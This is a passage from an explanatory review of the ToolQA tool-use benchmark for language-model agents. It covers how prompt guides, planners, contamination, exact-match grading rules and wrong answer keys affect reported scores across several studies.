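where π is the probability that the model gives to each action. To get there, the researchers ran the original model on the training questions with the advice for the right domain and recorded its trajectories. They then trained a copy to give the same probabilities to the same actions while hiding each piece of advice 90% of the time.

Two further rounds targeted the remaining errors. People read failed attempts and described each kind of mistake, and a language model found the steps where it occurred. The researchers inserted a short hint at those steps, recorded the improved action and trained the agent on it. The two rounds used 32 hints, each taking about 19 minutes of human work. With no advice in its prompt, the trained agent scored 91.8% after the first round, 95.7% after the second and 97.9% after the third.

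The test questions in all these results came from the same templates as the training questions. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with some templates kept out of training. Llama with tool descriptions scored 58.3% on the new templates, close to its earlier 61.0%, so the new questions were only slightly harder. With advice, it scored 74.7%, down from 88.4%. GPT-4o fell from 92.8% to 87.1%, and the trained agent fell from 97.9% to slightly below GPT-4o's new score.

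The advice thus raised scores by 27.4 points on familiar templates and 16.4 on new ones, so about 11 of the 27 points came from help specific to the familiar templates. The trained agent lost about as much on new templates, which suggests that it had learned the steps for known questions as well as general skills.

### Open models with a separate planner

In December 2025, Molinari and Ciravegna tested open models, which a company can run on its own machines without sending private data elsewhere. Their system, Reason-Plan-ReAct, divides the work between two agents to keep tool output from filling up the model's context, a particular problem for models that accept less text. A planner breaks the question into smaller ones in plain language. An executor, an ordinary ReAct agent, turns each one into tool calls and returns the result, so the planner never sees the failed calls.

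When a database tool returns more than 100 tokens, the harness also shows the executor only the first 100 and saves the complete output in a Python variable. The agent can then average 3,000 delays with a line of code that uses the variable, instead of copying 3,000 numbers into a program.

Molinari and Ciravegna reused the worked examples from 2023 and covered five domains. The table gives the average accuracy of their four larger models, and the bottom row averages the five domains.

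| Domain | Easy, ReAct | Easy, with planner | Hard, ReAct | Hard, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 63% | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| SciREX | 9% | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| Flights | 47% | 34% | 13% | 10% |
| Airbnb | 61% | 69% | 22% | 26% |
| Coffee | 55% | 66% | 8% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 46% | 19% | 21% |

The researchers conclude that the planner helps on hard questions. It raised scores on them in three of the five domains, but its average is higher than plain ReAct's only because of the coffee domain. Without coffee, ReAct averages 22% and the planner 20%. Scores also varied less between models with the planner in most domains.

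They tested whether ReAct had run out of turns, since it could take 20 steps and their own system up to 100. For gpt-oss-20b, the model that hit the limit most often, they reran ReAct with a limit of 100 on the questions that only their system had solved and where ReAct had run out of steps. Performance rose by only 4.8% on average, which rules out the step limit as the main cause, at least for that model. The test does not separate the effect of the planner from that of storing long outputs. Storage could explain much of the gain on hard coffee questions, many of which cover years of daily prices.

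Molinari and Ciravegna also tested two models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Neither scored above 11% in any hard domain, and both scored close to zero on flights and SciREX.

### One guide for the right kind of question

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues ran ToolQA's released ReAct agent, with its original tools and prompt, on GPT-5.6-luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Both models were set to low reasoning effort, which limits how much reasoning a model generates before it replies. The main test has 332 questions about the four tables, and the agent can make up to 20 calls per question.

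With twelve worked examples in the prompt and no further help, GPT-5.6-luna answered 59.3% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered 60.2%.

The help consisted of one guide of about 2,000 to 5,000 characters. Each table has two guides, one for looking up a single record and one for questions that combine many records. The second guide for the coffee table recommends using SQL and converting prices with CAST before aggregating them. This suggests that the database stores prices as text. If so, a query for the highest price without CAST would compare prices character by character and rank 99.5 above 120.3, because 9 comes after 1. The query would return a wrong answer without an error.

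The eight guides sit in a library of 785 documents, most of them about unrelated services such as hotel booking, and software has to pick one for each question. Shen and colleagues trained their selector on 318 other questions, running the agent on each of them with two different documents. They assume that the agent succeeds on question i with guide a with probability σ(u_a + η_i), where u_a is the usefulness of the guide, η_i is the easiness of the question and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If exactly one of guides a and b leads to success, the chance that it was a is then

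σ(u_a − u_b).

Question difficulty does not affect the comparison, so a guide gets no credit for being tried on easy questions. Questions where both runs succeed or both fail do not help determine which guide is better.

With the chosen guide, GPT-5.6-luna answered 77.1% of questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 78.3%. Most of the gain did not depend on the selector, since picking the document whose text was most similar to the question already gave 70.8% and 71.1%, respectively. Guides also did some harm. GPT-5.6-luna solved 75 questions only with a guide, but it solved 16 others only without one.

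GPT-5.6-luna improved much more on questions over many records, from 37% to 66%, than on lookup questions, from 86% to 90%. Scores rose from 52% to 92% on coffee and from 41% to 61% on flights, but stayed at 80.5% on Yelp.

Replacing the right guide with one for the same table but the wrong kind of question lowered success on the same questions by 17 to 25 points, depending on the model and question set. Replacing it with an unrelated document lowered success by 8 to 16 points.

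Shen and colleagues also ran 317 questions about SciREX, the agenda and DBLP, and scores were far lower. GPT-5.6-luna solved 20% without a guide and 26% with the right one, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 15% and 27%. On SciREX, the right guide didn't help at all. The researchers point out that ToolQA's tool cuts SciREX passages short and replaces the papers' tables with placeholders. Machine learning papers usually report their scores in tables, so the number needed to answer a question may not be in anything the agent can read.

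### Why the scores do not form a trend

The table compares the main results. "Advice" means written instructions for all six domains, and the scores for Molinari and Ciravegna are averages over their five domains.

| Study | Agent | Questions | Help in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues, 2023 | ReAct, GPT-3 | 800 easy, eight domains | Eight worked examples | 43.1% |
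| | ReAct, GPT-3.5 | 730 hard, seven domains | Eight worked examples | 8.2% |
| *Memento No More*, 2025 | Llama-3.1-70B | Test questions from a revised set, six domains | Tool descriptions | 61.0% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | Same | Tool descriptions and advice | 88.4% |
| | GPT-4o | Same | Tool descriptions and advice | 92.8% |
| | Trained Llama | Same | None | 97.9% |
| | GPT-4o | New templates, six domains | Tool descriptions and advice | 87.1% |
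| Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025 | ReAct, four open models | Easy / hard, five domains | Worked examples from 2023 | 47% / 19% |
| | With planner, same models | Easy / hard, five domains | Same examples, adapted | 46% / 21% |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | ReAct, GPT-5.6-luna | 332, four tables | Twelve worked examples | 59.3% |
| | ReAct, GPT-5.6-luna | Same | Examples and one chosen guide | 77.1% |
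| | ReAct, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Same | Twelve worked examples | 60.2% |
| | ReAct, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Same | Examples and one chosen guide | 78.3% |
| | ReAct, GPT-5.6-luna | 317, SciREX, agenda and DBLP | Twelve worked examples | 20% |

GPT-5.6-luna scored lower on ToolQA than the older GPT-4o, but the two were tested under different conditions, so the scores don't show that agents became worse. In *Memento No More*, GPT-4o scored 98.3% on the DBLP graph and 76.2% on the agenda, while GPT-5.6-luna solved about a fifth of a set made up of these two domains and SciREX. GPT-4o had tools that returned as many passages as it asked for, code to filter them, and pages of advice, and its question set left out the questions that no agent could reliably answer.

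Scores within a single domain also need caution when compared across studies. GPT-3 answered 90% of the easy coffee questions in 2023, while the four open models in the 2025 study averaged 55% with ReAct. The two studies used different prompts, and the 2025 average includes gpt-oss-20b, which often ran out of steps.

The 2023 and 2026 results on the four tables are the closest to a fair comparison, since both come from ToolQA's own agent and tools. In 2023, the best agent on the easy table questions averaged 63%, and a different agent did best on the hard ones, with 10%. In 2026, without a guide, both models solved 86% or 87% of the lookup questions and about 37% of the questions over many records. The comparison is inexact because Shen and colleagues sorted the questions into two kinds themselves and used twelve worked examples instead of eight, but most of the gain probably comes from better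 models. The 2026 models ran at low effort, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 would achieve.

### How much of a score is knowledge of the interface?

One can estimate how many failures come from missing knowledge by keeping the model fixed, changing only the prompt, and counting how many failures disappear. In *Memento No More*, advice in the prompt removed 70% of Llama's failures on familiar templates and 39% on new ones. In the study by Shen and colleagues, one guide removed 44% of GPT-5.6-luna's failures and 45% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. These figures are net of new failures that the guides caused. So for these models, roughly two failures in five came from missing knowledge that a few pages of text could supply.

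The original test gave agents little of that knowledge. Zhuang and colleagues chose their eight worked examples so that each tool appeared at least once, which left most kinds of question without an example. An agent that scored 8.2% on hard questions may have planned badly, lacked information about the tables, or both. The later gains from advice suggest that lack of information was a large part of the problem, although GPT-3.5 might not have used good advice as well as Llama-3.1-70B did.

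Some of the advice, however, teaches neither the interface nor a general skill, and gains from it reflect agreement with the people who wrote the answers. For the average number of reviews of businesses within five miles of a given one, a hint in *Memento No More* tells the agent to include every business inside a square of latitudes and longitudes, even those in the corners that are too far away. This matches the benchmark's method, so an agent that computed real distances would get a more accurate average but presumably no credit. Another hint only names the delay column to read, a choice that the question leaves open.

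Testing agents with guides is still reasonable. A company that connects an agent to its sales database can write down once what the columns mean, and it would be odd to judge the agent without those notes. But the scores without guides, and those on the new templates, are a better measure of how an agent copes with an unfamiliar database.

The choice of templates also affects how well the benchmark separates models. With advice, GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-70B by 4.4 points on familiar templates and by 12.4 points on new ones. The gap was wider on new templates because the advice no longer covered the exact steps, so the models had to work them out.

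## Does a correct answer show that the agent used the tools?

Zhuang and colleagues designed ToolQA on the reasoning that a correct answer must come from the tools because the model has never seen the data. This reasoning fails if the model has memorised the data, or can guess or work out the answer without the tools. In 2023 it held for most of the benchmark, but it is less reliable for models trained since then.

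### What ChatGPT answered without tools

When Zhuang and colleagues gave ChatGPT the ToolQA questions without tools, it answered 5.6% of the easy questions and 2.0% of the hard ones correctly. Of its 45 correct easy answers, 26 were in GSM8K, 15 were in Yelp, and 4 were among the 600 easy questions in the other six domains. The GSM8K answers are not evidence that it had memorised the data, because it was retrying problems it had already failed once.

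Some Yelp questions are easy to answer without the tools. Two templates, about whether a business is still open and whether it requires an appointment, have yes-or-no answers. Another asks for the state, and the data covers only eight metropolitan areas, so there are few possible answers. The template that asks for a postal code already includes it. Each template has about nine questions, so if the released questions follow the printed wording, a model could copy about nine postal codes and get about nine of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing at random.

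That makes 18, more than ChatGPT's total of 15, so ChatGPT probably declined to answer some questions. Zhuang and colleagues sent it only the question, with no instruction to guess. *MemToC* (2026), which tests what models do when a tool contradicts their memory, requires a best guess. Without that instruction, a no-tool score may be low partly because the model declined to guess.

### The gain from tools

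The gain from tools is a model's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them on the same questions. The table gives this gain for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, working as a ReAct agent.

| Domain | Easy, no tools | Easy, gain in points | Hard, no tools | Hard, gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0% | +81 | 2% | +15 |
| Yelp | 15% | +49 | 0% | +8 |
| Flights | 2% | +46 | 2% | +3 |
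| Airbnb | 0% | +29 | 2% | +5 |
| Agenda | 0% | +24 | 1% | +6 |
| DBLP | 0% | +23 | 4% | +1 |
| SciREX | 2% | 0 | 3% | +5 |
| GSM8K | 26% | -3 | none | none |
| Average | 5.6% | +31 | 2.0% | +6 |

With 100 questions per domain, chance can produce a difference of about five points at these low scores. The true gains on the hard questions for flights, Airbnb, DBLP and SciREX may therefore be zero.

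The gain from tools is harder to interpret when answers are easy to guess. Suppose a test asks whether each of 100 businesses is still open, and 80 are. A model that always answers "yes" scores 80%. With a table tool, it finds the right row for 50 businesses and answers "yes" for the rest. It gets the 50 right and about 40 of the others, for a score of about 90%. The gain is only about 10 points, although the model looked up half of the answers.

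In general, if an agent finds a share s of the answers with its tools and guesses the rest with accuracy g, then

score = s + (1 − s)g, gain = s(1 − g), and so s = gain / (1 − g).

In the example, s is 10 / 20, or 50%. For a question like the DL1575 one, g is close to zero, so the score, the gain and s are nearly equal.

The correction reverses the order of two models on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. Search raised MiniMax by 28.5 points to 73.0% and DeepSeek by 49.4 points to 69.8%. By the formula, search found 51% of the answers that MiniMax lacked and 62% of those that DeepSeek lacked.

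Allowing four attempts also makes memory look stronger than it is on a single attempt. If all questions were equally hard, MiniMax's pass@4 of 44.5% would mean a success rate of about 14% per attempt. Its actual rate per attempt lies between 14% and 44.5%.

### When tools do not help

When a search fails, agents often don't fall back on their best guess, although the formula assumes they do. *LiveBrowseComp* gave six models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving irrelevant and misleading ones. Average pass@4 was 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% with this search tool. MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models failed to give answers they could have given from memory, so a small or negative gain doesn't prove that an agent ignored its tools.

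Tools often failed to help in 2023, too. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) compared five ways of using a search engine or calculator against methods that used no tools. They tested four models on four question sets, and a no-tool method had the best average score in 10 of the 16 combinations. Neither of their two main no-tool methods was consistently better than the other, so they recommend testing several no-tool methods. On ToolQA's GSM8K questions, for example, asking ChatGPT to think step by step raised its no-tool score from 26% to 30%.

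Much newer agents gain a lot from search, as the BrowseComp results show, but some still do worse with tools. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on multiple-choice questions about citation graphs, and three scored lower with its seven tools than with none. Without tools, ten of the models scored below the 25% expected from random choice among the four options. The researchers conclude that the wrong options misled these models.

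### Does the trajectory settle it?

A tool call doesn't show that the agent needed the tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 18 kinds of task, including arithmetic, factual questions and tracing code. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could do about three quarters of such tasks without tools.

A stricter check is whether the answer contains something a tool returned. *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) uses this rule to separate correct answers that came through the tool from those that came from memory. The rule works for names but not for counts. When an agent lists Chao Zhang's collaborators and answers 6, no observation contains the number 6. The rule also classifies an answer as coming from the tool when the model already knew it and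 searched only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* found that more than half of the agents' queries started from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result.

*Peak-Then-Collapse* also measures the gain itself for several trained agents. One had stopped using its tools, and its gain of -0.4 points was not statistically different from zero. Others gained 11 to 14 points.

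Sun and colleagues also measured no-tool accuracy by difficulty. The six models averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones. The hard factual questions are about invented people, places and events, so no model can answer them from memory. But a model can sometimes solve a hard task by reasoning, and it has an even chance of guessing the answer to "Is 104729 prime?" Using data the model hasn't seen therefore doesn't guarantee that a question requires a tool. The 15.5% figure can't be used to estimate no-tool accuracy on ToolQA, which has different questions.

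### Is the data still unknown?

ToolQA's flight, coffee, Yelp and Airbnb data dates from 2022 or earlier, and anyone can download it from Kaggle. Zhuang and colleagues published the questions and answers in 2023. Developers have since trained many models on text from the web, and they seldom publish what that text included. Nobody can therefore rule out contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's data, questions or answers in training material. Recent scores for models answering ToolQA questions without tools would show whether contamination matters, but none appear to have been published.

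A model could answer some of the hard coffee questions without opening the table if it remembered one price to the cent. One such question is "What was the highest coffee price from 2009-12-23 to 2019-05-10?" Coffee futures peaked in spring 2011 at a little over $3 a pound, their highest price between 2000 and 2022, so every date range that includes the peak has the same answer. The peak falls near the middle of the table's dates, so about half of all ranges with random start and end dates include it. ChatGPT got only 2.3% of the hard coffee questions right without tools, but a newer model might do better.

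Asking a model to recite a table is a poor test of whether it has seen the table before. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) tried this with well-known public datasets. On Iris, a small table of flower measurements, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows correctly and Llama-8B completed 5. On two others, Adult and Titanic, every model scored close to zero, although the researchers' own tests found signs of contamination there. A model's failure to recite rows of ToolQA's flights table would therefore not show that it had never seen them.

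### Old questions against new ones

The best evidence on ToolQA itself comes from Shen and colleagues, who used the benchmark's own code to generate 332 new questions. These came from the same 82 templates as their 332 existing questions and excluded any that ToolQA had already published. With the guides their software chose, GPT-5.6-luna solved 256 of the existing questions and 256 of the new ones. With eight other ways of choosing guides, it solved an average of 237 existing and 232 new questions.

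If the model had been reciting published answers, it should have done much worse on the new questions. A small effect could still go unnoticed, because chance alone can move a score on 332 questions by four or five percentage points. The new questions also use the same templates and tables, so memory of either would help equally on both sets. Shen and colleagues' baseline without guides still had the tools, so it doesn't measure what the model knew.

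### Contamination in database benchmarks

Another way to test for memorization is to reword the questions. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did this for four text-to-SQL benchmarks. GPT-5 wrote ten versions of each question, and a program ranked them by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original. Six models then wrote queries for the original and reworded questions.

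On Spider, the oldest of the four benchmarks, the most distant rewordings lowered every model's accuracy by more than 10 points. Accuracy also fell on the two benchmarks from 2019, but hardly changed on BIRD, the newest. The researchers measured the trend with Kendall's τ, which is -1 if accuracy falls with every step away from the original wording and 1 if it always rises. τ was mostly between -0.6 and -0.95 on the three older benchmarks and between about -0.46 and -0.11 on BIRD.

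Safarzadeh and colleagues call this "contamination-like behavior". Their caution is warranted, because there are only four benchmarks and they differ in more than age. BIRD's questions are harder, so models have less accuracy to lose on them. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning, since people judged only a little over 85% of a sample equivalent to the original. But that share did not vary with distance, so changes in meaning can't explain the downward trend.

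### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same data | Recall of published answers | Memory of the data and templates | Small; ToolQA's generator is public |
| Questions about new facts | Recall of the data | Later models may have seen the facts | Skilled work, repeated regularly |
| Invented data | Recall of real facts | Guessing, and leaks after publication | Less realistic data |
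| Altered values or names | Recall of the original data | Guessing, and agents that distrust the tool | Keeping the altered data consistent |
| Hidden test set | Training on its questions and answers | Memory of public data | Someone has to run the grading |
| No network access | Looking up the answers online | Anything learned in training | Replacing online tools |

Questions about new facts take the most work to write. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, written by professional annotators, that depend on events from the previous 90 days. Three other people tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Separate reviewers checked the answer and looked for older sources that revealed it. Every model scored below 2% without tools, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed similar effort on both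 sets, so harder questions probably don't explain the drop. But the questions stop ruling out answers from memory once developers train models on text from those 90 days.

Altering the data takes less work and directly tests whether the agent used the tools. The answer to the DL1575 question is -10, but if a tester changes the flight's arrival delay in the table from -17 to -5, the right answer becomes 2. An agent that reads the table will answer 2, and one that remembers the original will answer -10. The tester must also change the arrival time and the flight's duration to keep the table consistent.

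A drawback of altering values is that a sensible agent may doubt the false ones. *MemToC* gives models both correct and incorrect tool results, and credits a model for keeping its own correct answer when the tool is wrong. With an altered ToolQA table, the same behaviour would be marked wrong. Changing names instead avoids this problem. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026), a study of how models repair errors in tables, compares original tables with versions about renamed entities. For ToolQA, a tester could give the Yelp businesses invented names and leave the rest of the table unchanged.

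Hidden test sets, such as ClaimDB's, keep answers out of training data. They don't help if the model has memorised the public database behind the questions. Anyone who tests a model through a company's online service also sends that company the questions.

Cutting off the network matters most for agents that can search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes three kinds of leak. A search result may reveal the benchmark's name or a question's identifier, a page may contain material about the question, or a page may contain both the question and its answer. ToolQA's repository would be a leak of the third kind. The original agents had no web search, but their calculator sends its input to WolframAlpha online, so an offline test would need a different calculator.

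## How are answers graded, and how often is the answer key wrong?

ToolQA grades by exact match after some format clean-up, so an agent that looked up the right data can still be marked wrong because it wrote the answer differently or because the reference answer is wrong.

### What the clean-up changes

Zhuang and colleagues write that they normalise both answers "to ensure uniformity in format", but they don't list the steps. Many question-answering tests use a routine from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The routine puts text in lower case and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces, according to the documentation for the *squad* module in AllenNLP, a language-processing library. If ToolQA normalises answers the same way, it would give the results below. The -10 comes from the DL1575 question, and the other answers are invented.

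| Reference answer | Agent's answer | What the program compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,001 | 1001 | 1001 and 1001 | Rightly accepted |
| 2.0% | 2% | 20 and 2 | Rejected, though equal |
| 30.4% | 30.43% | 304 and 3043 | Rejected, though more precise |
| 2 hours | 120 minutes | 2 hours and 120 minutes | Rejected, though equal |
| -10 | 10 | 10 and 10 | Accepted, though wrong |

The grading routine treats the minus sign as punctuation and removes it, so an agent that subtracted DL1575's delays in the wrong order would pass. A 3% fall in the coffee price would also match a 3% rise.

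Rounding and units are a problem because the templates seldom specify them. The code Zhuang and colleagues published for the percentage of delayed flights gives one decimal place and a percent sign, but the question mentions neither. Another template asks for a flight's average speed without naming a unit. None of the eight worked examples in the prompt shows an average, so an agent has to guess how many decimals to give.

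One example may teach agents to shorten names. The retrieved passage places Stephen's opera performance at the "Lyric Opera House", but the example answers "Lyric Opera". An agent that does the same fails whenever the reference answer has the full name. To prevent this, *Memento No More* includes a hint telling the agent to copy a place's name exactly as the document gives it.

### Questions with several right answers

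At least eight of ToolQA's templates ask for a list, such as a paper's authors or everyone who is unavailable at a certain time. Five names can appear in 120 orders, and a plain text comparison accepts only one. This is a bigger problem for lists of unavailable people, which have no usual order as author lists do. *Memento No More* removes part of the uncertainty by telling the agent, in the question about authors, to separate the names with a comma and a space.

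*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) uses a looser exact match that ignores the order of list items, duplicates and rounding errors. A similar rule would fix most of ToolQA's formatting problems, since its answers are mainly numbers, names and short lists.

Ties can give a question several right answers. Yelp rounds its ratings to half stars, so there are only nine possible values. If 12 cafés in a city have five stars, all 12 are right answers to the question of which café has the highest rating, but ToolQA's file lists only one. An agent that picks one of the 12 at random has a one in 12 chance of passing. An agent that takes the first row of a sorted table passes if the program that produced the reference answer took the same row.

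A template that asks when to schedule a meeting with someone between 9:00 AM and 6:00 PM has a similar problem, because it doesn't give the meeting's length. If the person is busy only from 10:00 to 11:00 AM, an agent could reasonably offer 9:00 to 10:00 AM, 11:00 AM to 6:00 PM, or both.

SQuAD's own script can handle several right answers because it compares a response with each reference answer and keeps the best score. ToolQA could do the same if its generator saved every tied business.

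### Grading the calls instead of the answer

A benchmark can instead compare the agent's tool calls with a fixed correct sequence. This shows which step went wrong, but it marks other valid routes as incorrect. For example, the prompt's solution to the DL1575 question uses the flight's two delays. An agent that used the scheduled and actual durations instead would also get -10, but it would fail.

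In *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how common valid alternatives to the labelled tools are in Tool-DE, a benchmark for software that searches a large library for the tools an agent needs. Each of its 7,360 queries has one labelled combination of tools. For a request to list historical events on a given date, the label names one tool, although at least four others in the library do the same thing.

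To find the missing alternatives, a language model split each query into single steps, and an embedding model found 20 candidate tools for each step. A second language model checked whether each candidate could replace the labelled tool. A third checked the resulting combinations and rejected invalid ones, such as those that needed to pass a login token from one platform to another. The researchers found an alternative tool for 67.9% of the steps, and an average of 5.3 valid combinations per query.

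They then gave each search result L its best score against any valid combination C:

score = max over C of NDCG(L, C),

where NDCG measures how close to the top of the list the right tools appear. Across eight search models, the average score rose by 5 to 7 points. A rise was guaranteed, because the best of several scores cannot be lower than the score for the labelled combination alone. The change in the gap between models is more informative. Search models trained for this kind of task had led their untrained versions by 6.4 and 7.2 points, but the leads shrank to 4.5 and 3.8. So 30% to 47% of the apparent gain from training came from matching the benchmark's choice among equivalent tools.

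No person checked the alternatives, although the researchers told the second model to reject doubtful ones. The figures also measure only the search for tools, not how much a whole agent's score would change.

### Scripts and language-model judges

The Data Agent Benchmark has a separate checking script for each question. The scripts can allow for rounding or a different order, but they also accept a response that contains the right answer along with wrong ones, so an agent asked for the best café could pass by listing every café in the city. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* reports a similar "contains" score alongside exact match, but treats it only as an upper bound.

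A language model can also grade answers. *PoTRE* (2026) lists correct answers that strict exact match rejected but a model judge accepted, such as 7/5 for 1.4 and "Option I" for "I". In *ToolComp* (2025), a test of questions that need several tools, the judge can label an answer "correct with bad formatting", which counts as a success.

LLM judges also make mistakes. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* describes its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, as lenient, with a high rate of false positives. *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about real estate, compared exact match with gpt-oss-120b as judge. For four models, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.4 points. But the judge rejected correct lists that were in reverse order and accepted a list of items as the answer to a "how many" question. Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances offset each other in the total, so similar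 scores don't show that a judge grades individual answers well.

A written rubric can prevent some of these errors. Under the rubric in *ToolFailBench* (2026), judges should treat "$1,001" and "1,001.00" as the same number and accept 4237.29 as reasonable rounding for 5000/1.18. For ToolQA, a program could apply both rules without a judge.

### An audit of two text-to-SQL benchmarks

A wrong reference answer makes grading unreliable under any grading rule. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* reports how often human annotators got the reference queries wrong in two widely used tests. Four researchers checked all 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public.

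First, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model tested each reference query by running smaller queries on the database, in up to 30 rounds, and wrote a report. Two researchers then independently checked every question the agent had flagged, and all four researchers discussed any disagreements. Finally, they looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added the errors found in an earlier review by experts at Arcwise.

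They found errors in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider questions (62.8%). Arcwise had found errors in 161 of the BIRD questions (32.3%). The table shows the four kinds of error, and some questions have more than one.

| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example from BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query misreads the data or schema | 152 | 44 | A question is about the owner of a post, but the query uses everyone who edited it |
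| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the end points of a range, but the query includes them |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables |
| The annotator's background knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | A query about grades 1 to 12 also counts kindergarten |

The rates depend partly on a strict definition, which counts an ambiguous question as an error even if the reference query follows a reasonable reading of it. Excluding every question marked as ambiguous still leaves 185 BIRD questions with an error, or 37%. In Spider, some of the ambiguity concerned format. Seven reference queries remove quotation marks from the results, and the grader fails any agent that doesn't, although this requirement isn't in the questions.

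The Spider team updated its reference queries on 29 October 2025, after the researchers had copied them, so the 62.8% figure applies to an older version.

### How corrections changed the scores of 16 agents

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers sampled 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set of 1,534 and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 queries, 19 questions and 17 notes that explain terms.

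The researchers also changed the database in six cases, because a wrong query happened to return the right result. One question asks for the driver with the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so a query that sorts them directly ranks 2:10 as slower than 11:00. The existing laps did not expose this mistake, so they added one of just over 11 minutes.

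They then ran 16 agents from BIRD's public leaderboard on both versions of the 100 questions. Twelve scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. On average, 16.4 answers per agent changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, a net gain of about 8 points. CHESS improved the most, from 62% to 81%, and SFT CodeS-15B dropped the most, from 56% to 52%. The table shows some of the changes in rank.

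| Agent | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | Tied for 1 |
| CHESS | 7 | Tied for 1 |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

Spearman's correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between rankings on the original 100 questions and on the full development set was 0.85, so the sample represented the set well. The correlation between rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions was 0.32, which is not statistically different from zero.

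Ranks exaggerate the changes. GSR's accuracy rose slightly, but it fell nine places because other agents improved more. On 100 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so agents with similar scores could easily swap places on another sample. The corrected answers may also favour some agents, because the researchers revised each question until they agreed with their own o3-based agent, for at most three rounds.

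Even so, the individual cases show that many of the original failures were correct answers marked wrong. For 12 questions, correcting only the reference query changed CHESS's grade from wrong to right. In five of these, the annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT and so counted duplicates. SFT CodeS-15B had made the same mistake in two of the five, and lost those points when the researchers corrected the reference queries.

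### Which of these errors can occur in ToolQA?

ToolQA's programs rule out some of these mistakes. Each table question uses a single table, so a program can't join tables wrongly. Nobody writes a separate query for each question, which prevents errors that affect only one answer.

But a mistake in a template's program affects every question from that template, about 12 on average. Programs also don't make ambiguous questions clear. The delayed-flights question would still have eight possible answers even if the program computed one of them correctly.

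*Memento No More* gives the most detailed published account of faults in ToolQA. Its researchers checked the six domains they used before training their agent:

| Domain | Questions in ToolQA | Questions kept | Faults they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 200 | 200 | One template asks about flights longer than 500 miles, but its answers count those longer than 300 |
| Coffee | 230 | 230 | Wrong answers about price ranges; some questions compare a date with a previous day that is missing from the table |
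| Yelp | 200 | 180 | Several rows match; details such as an address are missing; some distances are wrong |
| Airbnb | 200 | 168 | Several rows match; some answers are wrong |
| DBLP | 200 | 168 | The indexes of authors and papers contradict each other and the graph |
| Agenda | 200 | 140 | The retriever does not reliably find the passages needed |

The researchers give the total as 1,076, but their counts for the six domains add up to 1,086. Neither total is a count of faulty questions, because in flights and coffee the researchers kept every question and corrected the wording or the answers. In DBLP, they generated replacements for some of the questions they removed, so they may have removed more than 32 of the originals.

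The agenda faults also differ from the rest. Most of the removed agenda questions may have had correct reference answers that an agent could not find with the retriever it was given, so a team with a better search tool could reasonably keep them.

The printed code for the template about the percentage of delayed flights counts cancelled flights, but the researchers report no fault in that template. The released answers may come from a corrected program, or the check may have missed the error.

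ToolQA's public repository contains little record of these faults. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed one open issue there in November 2023. According to PT-Edge, another index, the repository did not change between August 2023 and April 2026. Anyone who downloads the questions from it therefore has to find and correct the faults again, and two teams that do this separately may produce different tests under the same name.

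### What a wrong answer key does to a score

Suppose that a share w of the reference answers is wrong. Let a be the agent's true accuracy and b the chance that it gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the agent finds all the questions equally hard, its expected score is

(1 − w)a + wb.

The template about flights over 500 miles makes up about 10 of the 100 hard flight questions, so w is at least 10% there. This hardly mattered in 2023, when GPT-3.5 scored 5% on the hard flight questions, because the formula gives a true accuracy of about 5.6% if b is zero. For an agent with a true accuracy of 95%, the same errors lower the score to 85.5%.

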